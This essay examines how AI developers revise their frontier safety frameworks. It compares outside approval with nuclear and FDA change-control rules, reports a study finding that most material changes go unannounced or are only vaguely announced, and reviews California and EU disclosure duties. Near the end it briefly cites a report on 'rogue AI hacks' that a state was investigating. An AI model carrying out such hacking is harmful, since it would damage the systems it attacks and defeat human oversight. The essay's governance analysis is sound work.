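On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold. The review may not have prompted the declaration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic had told investors earlier in the week of METR's publication that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic also justified the declaration by what it expected from future models, whereas METR's finding concerned models from July.

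The dates don't rule out influence either. METR had been asking Anthropic's researchers about acceleration since August, and Anthropic must have read the findings before publication, because it redacted them. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. None of this shows whether he would have decided differently, or later, without the review.

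The declaration may not make the next outside review compulsory. Anthropic must get one only if the LTBT requests it or if the company concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, and the day before the declaration it had judged that its newest model had not. Anthropic has voluntarily promised evaluators deep access.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Outside involvement is set to grow. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

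In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

The announced terms do not give these auditors approval over changes to safety frameworks. Whether they will review such changes at all depends on the coming standards. Internal controls are procedures that stop one person from doing something important unchecked, and they should cover amendments to a safety framework. If the standards include amendments, an auditor could report a change that skipped the company's own approval process, but would pass one that followed it, however much the change weakened the rule.

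### Nuclear plants and the screening test

American nuclear power stations make hundreds of small changes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not examine them all beforehand. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and gives the calculated effects of various accidents. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which departures from that report the owner may make alone and which need a licence amendment.

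Suppose an owner wants to replace a valve that closes in 10 seconds with a sturdier one that takes 12, and the safety analysis relies on the valve to limit a release of radiation. The owner first screens the change by checking whether it could adversely affect a function described in the analysis. Repainting the valve could not, so it would need no further evaluation, but because slower closing could, the owner must compare the replacement with eight criteria. Several are met if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction. Others cover new kinds of accident, limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and changes to the method of calculation. If the change meets any of the eight, the owner needs the NRC's permission.

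Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in the radiation dose from an accident is "minimal" if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25 rem, the gap is 15 rem, so the owner may add up to 1.5 rem. If the slower valve raises the dose to 11 rem and meets none of the other criteria, the owner can install it, keep a written justification and include a summary in its next report to the NRC, which is due at least every two years. If the dose would rise to 12 rem, the owner needs the NRC's approval before replacing the old valve.

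Some parts of the licence, called technical specifications, are outside this sorting altogether. The owner can never change them alone, however trivial the edit.

One weakness of this arrangement that matters for AI is that small changes can add up. Each change slightly narrows the gap between the dose and the limit, but the owner measures the next change from the new dose. Ten changes that each used the full allowance would raise the dose from 10 rem to almost 20 without any outside approval. Rules for AI frameworks should measure each change from the last version that an outsider approved.

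The other weakness is that the owner applies the test to its own changes. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. It sought approval for some related changes but concluded that the new design itself did not need a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the generators leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. Neither of the plant's reactors ran again. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed an opportunity in 2009 to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation. Because of how Edison answered the screening questions, nobody attempted a full review, though one might not have caught the design error.

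A test for which changes need approval can be too strict. Until the NRC rewrote its regulation in 1999, a change needed approval if it might increase the probability of an accident at all. Read literally, that included unimportant changes. The NRC revised the test to require a "more than minimal" increase so that it could spend its time on changes that mattered.

### Medical devices and approval in advance

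Software that learns from data creates a similar problem for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer may want to retrain a diagnostic program several times a year, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

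The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for developing and testing each modification, including the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might interact.

For example, the approved plan for a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that the new version detects at least 92% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and does no worse than the old one for any age group. If a new version detects 94% overall but does worse for patients over 80, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. If a later version passes both tests, the manufacturer can release it at once and keep the records. A version that also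 looks for tumours is outside the plan, however accurate it is, and needs a new submission. Changing the plan generally needs one too, so a manufacturer that misses the 92% target can't simply lower it to 90%.

A predetermined change control plan is in effect a set of revision triggers that an outsider has approved in advance. It addresses the risk that a developer will write its own conditions loosely, and it moves the delay to the start, when there is less commercial pressure. Like other triggers, it covers only changes that somebody foresaw. The nuclear regulation can sort any change, but someone has to judge at the time how to sort it.

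### One AI rule change under each regime

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, eight days before it announced that it had met the standard. Removing a class of attacker from a safeguard could clearly have an adverse effect, so under a screening test like the nuclear one, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing, before the launch, why the change did not raise the risk of theft more than minimally. If the change only clarified what the standard had always meant, as Karnofsky's account suggests, Anthropic could have used earlier documents to make that case. If it could not make the case, an outsider would have had to approve the change.

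The answer would have been quicker under a plan like the FDA's. Anthropic could have listed in advance which parts of the standard it expected to adjust, such as the limit on how fast data can leave its systems, and which tests any replacement must pass. Unless insiders had been on the list, the footnote would have needed new approval.

Both arrangements need something to compare a change with. A nuclear plant has thousands of pages of safety analysis and a numerical figure for the radiation dose. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that talk of auditing is therefore premature. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather outsiders produced and published much more evidence first.

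That objection is strong against asking an outsider to certify that a model is safe, but weaker against asking one to approve changes to rules. An approver can see that a new version excludes attackers whom the old one included, or drops a promise to define the next safety level, without a mature science of AI risk. The approver could start with a short list of protected commitments, like a plant's technical specifications, and refuse to let the developer remove one without published reasons and evidence. Judging that evidence would often be hard, but the old commitment would remain in force in the meantime, which is the main protection that sign-off offers.

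### Can a reviewer afford to say no?

A reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be agreeable. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers supply the access and computing credits it needs. A company that disliked its findings could offer less next time or invite a friendlier reviewer. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, so this pressure is not overwhelming, but a reviewer might behave differently if a refusal could delay a launch worth billions.

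Cotra replies that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a lenient one. But scientists can't judge evidence that is redacted, and the November redactions covered the evidence that mattered most. Taking the choice away from the company would help more. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees paid by the industry it regulates, but a plant owner who dislikes a decision can't choose another regulator. Anthropic has gone part of the way by giving its trustees the power to approve reviewers for its formal process. It could also let the trustees appoint those reviewers.

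Access raises the same issue, because a company that grants it voluntarily can also refuse it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for letting METR investigate, accepts the redactions in exchange, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest. A reviewer with the power to block a change can more simply withhold approval until it has seen what it needs, leaving the old rule in force in the meantime.

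Delay is therefore a drawback of outside sign-off. METR published its findings on Anthropic's July models sixteen weeks after the date they applied to. Anthropic issued five versions of its RSP in 2026, about 34 days apart. An approver who took 30 days to review each would have been working almost continuously, and each faulty definition would have stayed in force a month longer. Requiring approval only for changes that loosen a protected commitment would remove much of this burden, since corrections and tightening edits could take effect at once. Given what happened at San Onofre, the developer should not classify the changes unchecked, but an approver could inspect a list of minor edits in an afternoon and call back any that looked misclassified.

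There may also be too few qualified people. The EU's code excuses developers from outside evaluation of a model if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. METR's investigation took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to cover one kind of risk at one company. At that rate, doing the same twice a year at all six companies that agreed to hire auditors would take roughly 330 person-weeks a year, or about seven full-time staff. Covering four kinds of risk would take about 29 staff.

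These are small numbers for an industry of this size, but few people have the skills, and most of those who do could earn far more at a developer, where their shares would disqualify them from this work. Approving rule changes would require even fewer people, because most of the work in METR's investigation went into measuring how the models had affected the pace of research. Reading an amendment, asking for the evidence behind it and rejecting it takes less time, provided the developer has agreed beforehand to accept the decision.

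## Can a public record of changes prevent quiet erosion?

People with the power to approve an amendment can ask the developer what it changes, but everyone else depends on the record the developer publishes. Anthropic has published a redline for five of its eight revisions of the RSP, while xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of what it changed.

### What readers learn from each form of record

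Suppose the imaginary developer's rule reads "We will apply the pathogen filter to every model", and the developer changes "every model" to "our most capable models". The rule then no longer requires the filter for its smaller models. The public record determines how much of this change a reader can discover.

| Form of record | What the developer publishes | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
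| Replaced file | The new document at the old web address | Nothing about the change, unless the reader kept the old file |
| Announcement | "We have refined our safeguards" | Something about safeguards has changed |
| Itemised changelog | "Updated the scope of the pathogen filter" | Which rule changed, but not in which direction |
| Redline | The old phrase struck out and the new one inserted | The exact change, but not the reason or how much it matters |
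| Archived versions | Both documents in full | The same as from a redline, after comparing the two |

A careful announcement or changelog could quote both phrases, but many are as vague as these.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were harmless, such as Google DeepMind's correction to the spelling of a contributor's surname. But Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the abilities of the current frontier to only those that exceed them, and kept the label "version 1.1". Two people who downloaded that version a few months apart in 2025 could have had different rules.

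A changelog is hard to check if the old versions are gone. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written with regulation in mind, describes four versions, but when Zhu looked, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. Zhu also had to get fourteen of the study's files from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages.

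Software produces a redline by comparing the two texts, so a redline can't leave out a change. It works best for small revisions, because if a company rewrites its whole policy, the redline strikes out nearly everything and helps the reader little. Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### Measuring what companies leave out

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and everything they had published about their revisions. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver.

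In this study, a commitment is any statement in which the company takes on a practice, whether firmly or tentatively. A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firm the duty is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

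For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account without reading the two frameworks. There are three possible answers:

- announced, if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction
- partially announced, if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance
- silent, if the account does not identify the change at all

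The silent revision rate then has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between version 2.2 and version 3.0. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. Silent changes made up 31% of the total (the lenient rate), or 67% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate).

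Anthropic explained only some of the changes in version 3.0. It gave its reasons for ending the implied pause at length, and Zhu counts that change as announced. But it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards. A reader relying on Anthropic's account would have missed many of the changes.

### Two-thirds of changes not clearly identified

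Companies had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 were silent or only partially announced, a strict rate of 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only the 118 silent changes, was 30%.

The other four revisions were xAI's. Zhu leaves their 88 material changes out of both rates because xAI published no account to check them against. This is reasonable for studying the quality of published accounts, but it means the rates don't reflect xAI's lack of one. Counting its changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

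Longer accounts were not clearly better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67% (lower is better). Google DeepMind's changelog for version 3.1 of its framework had 358 words and a rate of 48%, the lowest of the eight. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, although eight revisions are too few to measure this precisely. Itemised changelogs as a group did slightly better than prose announcements, at 61% against 70%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

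Zhu also examined one revision that had a redline, from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The redline marked all five material changes. Anthropic's changelog and version history omitted one of them and indicated another only vaguely. Anthropic did not publicly state, in the redline or elsewhere, whether those two changes loosened or tightened the policy.

The twelve revisions made 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but the share is still 70% without them. The 75% excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes, so the 75% doesn't measure how much the frameworks weakened overall.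 A single revision by Meta accounts for 57 of the additions.

Companies mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but more vaguely. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every change were independent, but changes within one revision are not independent.

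Google DeepMind's 2025 revision of its framework, for example, made one threshold vaguer. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", but version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". The older text also covered models that could be used to speed up research this way, while the newer text covers only models that have been. The company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Because "2x" was only an example, Google DeepMind could argue that its rule had never depended on the number. But without a number or a specific baseline period, outsiders will find it much harder to argue that a model has crossed the threshold.

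Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In its 2026 revision, it changed this to at least every twelve months. The changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which a reader could easily take to mean more frequent reviews. California and the EU code both require at least one review a year, and neither prevented Microsoft from keeping its six-month schedule.

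### How much weight the numbers can bear

Claude models made Zhu's main classifications under the direction of one author, who wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. That overlap is at least awkward, although nothing suggests that it skewed the results.

Two further Claude models coded a sample and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about how well companies had announced them. Their agreement scores on announcements were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

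When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. So the finding that companies fail to identify most changes clearly is fairly solid, but the share of changes they do not mention at all depends heavily on how one reads vague sentences.

The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting. It falls to 49% if readers only need to know whether a section of the framework changed, since one announced change is then enough to alert them. Every change also counts equally, so ending a pause commitment counts as much as lengthening a review interval. A company that explained its one important loosening but left out ten trivial ones would score badly.

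Nobody has computed the same rate for, say, hospital protocols or bank risk policies, so 64 per cent may be normal for documents of this kind. Zhu also did not trace every revision. The twelve do not include version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to define ASL-4 in advance.

The study is not evidence of intent either. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first, from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch, is that specialists see only their own part of the work. Changelog writers would then record the changes they had meant to make and overlook the rest, which would leave gaps but would not make weakenings harder to spot. The second is that organisations describe themselves in ways that please outsiders, which would make weakenings harder to spot. Zhu thinks the results fit the second explanation better. That may be so, but the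 support is modest, because weakenings went unmentioned only slightly more often than strengthenings. The difference may simply arise because people who are proud of a new safeguard describe it more fully.

### Changes without stated reasons

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. Both revisions lowered the companies' scores on several criteria, and neither company clearly justified the changes that lowered them.

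In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances, but changed this to "we may notify" in August. Zhu counted 17 weakened commitments, ten strengthened and seven new in the same revision. xAI may have had good reasons for weakening some commitments, but it gave none, so readers cannot tell which changes were justified.

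Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public document while strengthening its practices, and that some changes will correct an earlier mistake. Without a changelog and stated reasons, an outsider has trouble telling a correction from a weakened commitment. They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as proof that a company can explain its changes in detail.

That verdict and Zhu's 67% are about the same revision, and both are fair. Anthropic explained why it had changed direction but didn't list everything it had changed. Readers need the explanation to decide whether to trust the company, and the list to check whether it keeps its promises. A compliance reviewer who reads only the current text would never look for a safeguard the company had dropped from it.

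### Outside trackers

Outsiders can keep their own record. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, runs a Watchtower that logs edits to their policies, including unannounced ones. Open Terms Archive records dated changes to terms of service and privacy policies. ConductAtlas says its *AI governance observatory*, which also covers safety frameworks, tracks 9,467 provisions across 59 AI platforms.

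Companies cannot edit these records, as they can a changelog. A tracker that saves a page every day will also catch changes to a file whose label stays the same. But it can save only what a company has made public, and it can't show why the company made a change. An important edit to a safety framework may also get very little attention among about 160 provisions per platform, many of them about data and privacy. Someone has to notice that "including" has become "such as" and work out how that affects the rule.

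Trackers also miss changes in a rule's meaning when its text stays the same. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to the safety report released with the model, which set out narrower conditions for the extra safeguards. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI explained what its rule meant in a separate document, so a comparison of two versions of the framework would have shown no change.

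### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets companies write their own safety rules and gives the state some means of checking on them. New York and Illinois have followed its example, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (California Legislature) sets out the duties that apply when a large developer changes its framework. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out equivalent duties for developers that choose to sign.

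| | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty applies | Any material modification | Any update |
| What the company must provide | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework, with a version number, a date and a changelog of how and why it changed |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
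| Redactions | Allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security, if the company describes them | None in the AI Office's copy |

California's deadline allows a company to change a rule first and tell the public later. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, and published the change before the launch. If the law had been in force, the company could have waited until 22 days after the launch to publish it.

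California also requires a framework to describe how the developer will update it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". This comes close to requiring revision triggers, but a developer that has no such criteria can apparently comply without adopting any.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty applies to a company that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. A company that expects to break a commitment can therefore avoid violating its framework by first deleting the commitment and publishing a justification, which the law does not require to be a good one.

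No enforcement action over a poorly explained revision is publicly known so far in the EU or California. The European Commission was due to gain its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In September 2026, California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI and said the state was monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

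A lawsuit followed in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case is about how OpenAI built and tested its models, so it does not test the duty to explain revisions. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had already reported that the act did not cover the hacking incident the state was investigating.

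There is little sign yet that the Californian duty has made changelogs more complete. In Zhu's study, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the act took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few for that increase to be meaningful, but a large improvement would probably have been visible.

### A duty to list every material change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company that used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve would have to say so. It could no longer comply by reporting that it had "adjusted" its review schedule.

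A complete list does not have to be long. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had 86 material changes. At 30 words each, the list would be about 2,600 words, less than a fifth of the length of Anthropic's published account. The company could also compile the list much more easily than an outsider, since its staff wrote the amendments.

Deciding what belongs on the list is harder. California's law does not define a "material modification". Zhu's six tests are a plausible starting point, and coders applied them consistently, at least when they were similar AI models. But a company will be tempted to call a loosening a clarification, and sometimes that will be justified, as it may have been for Anthropic's 2025 footnote about insiders. In such cases, the company could list the change, quote both wordings and say that it does not consider the rule any weaker, so that readers can judge for themselves.

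A company might also hide one important loosening among a hundred trivial entries. Listing loosenings first, under their own heading, would make this harder. The AI Office already receives every update from companies that have signed the code, so it could check each changelog against the old and new texts.

### What happened when researchers checked clinical trials

Medicine has had public records of this kind for years. Researchers pre-register the outcomes that a clinical trial will measure, such as deaths within a year, so that they can't report only the ones that turned out well. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like a success. Researchers may still change their outcomes, but reporting guidelines require them to declare and explain the change.

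The COMPare project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, *Trials*, 2019) took every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks and compared the reported outcomes with the registered ones. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their main registered outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them.

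The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, or 40%, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The team also found that many editors misunderstood the rules their own journals had endorsed.

Editors at another of the journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, replied that outcomes chosen in advance sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong. Karnofsky makes much the same argument when he says people should judge a revision to a safety policy on its merits. The editors' point is true, but it does not answer COMPare's complaint. The guidelines already allowed researchers to replace a bad outcome, and COMPare objected only when they did not disclose the change.

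A public register, a clear rule and a free checking service were not enough to get most of the errors corrected. Editors could demand corrections but often did not, and AI safety frameworks have no editor. Slow corrections would also be less useful for these frameworks, because at Anthropic's 2026 pace of revision, a correction that took 99 days would usually concern a version the company had already replaced.

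In other ways, the AI record should be easier to police. Medical journals publish thousands of trials a year, whereas Zhu found only 19 labelled revisions of frontier frameworks in total, so a handful of people could read them all closely. Researchers at competing companies also have a reason to read them.

### Noticing a change and stopping it

Publicity can stop a company from loosening a rule only if the company cares more about the criticism than about what it would gain. Suppose again that leaders gain 6 from dropping a sound rule and 10 from dropping an outdated one, and that public criticism would harm them by 8. If a change has a 30% chance of being noticed, the expected harm is 2.4, and they will drop both rules. If a complete public list of changes raises that chance to 90%, the expected harm is 7.2, and they will drop only the outdated rule. But if the gain from dropping the sound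 rule rises above 8, they will drop it even if the change is certain to be noticed.

A public list of changes should therefore work best against quiet erosion, which consists mostly of small edits that a company makes because nobody is likely to object. It will do much less to prevent a large change that the company is prepared to defend. Anthropic removed its implied pause publicly and did not restore it after the Future of Life Institute's panel recommended doing so. The change in the footnote about insiders also stood, although it drew criticism within days.

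Readers sometimes get a rule changed. In version 3.1, for example, Anthropic cleared up an ambiguity that readers had found in its automated-research threshold. Anthropic had little to lose, and public scrutiny is probably most effective in such cases, where a company has no strong reason to keep a mistake.

A developer could strengthen the record by promising that no loosening takes effect until it appears on the list. If the imaginary developer changed "every model" to "our most capable models" without listing the change, it would still have to filter its smaller models. Anyone who found the omission could hold the company to the old wording without having to persuade it to reverse the change. An independent party, such as the biosafety panel or an outside approver, would need to rule on disputed omissions. The company would also have good reason to keep its list complete, because it would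 gain nothing from an unlisted loosening.
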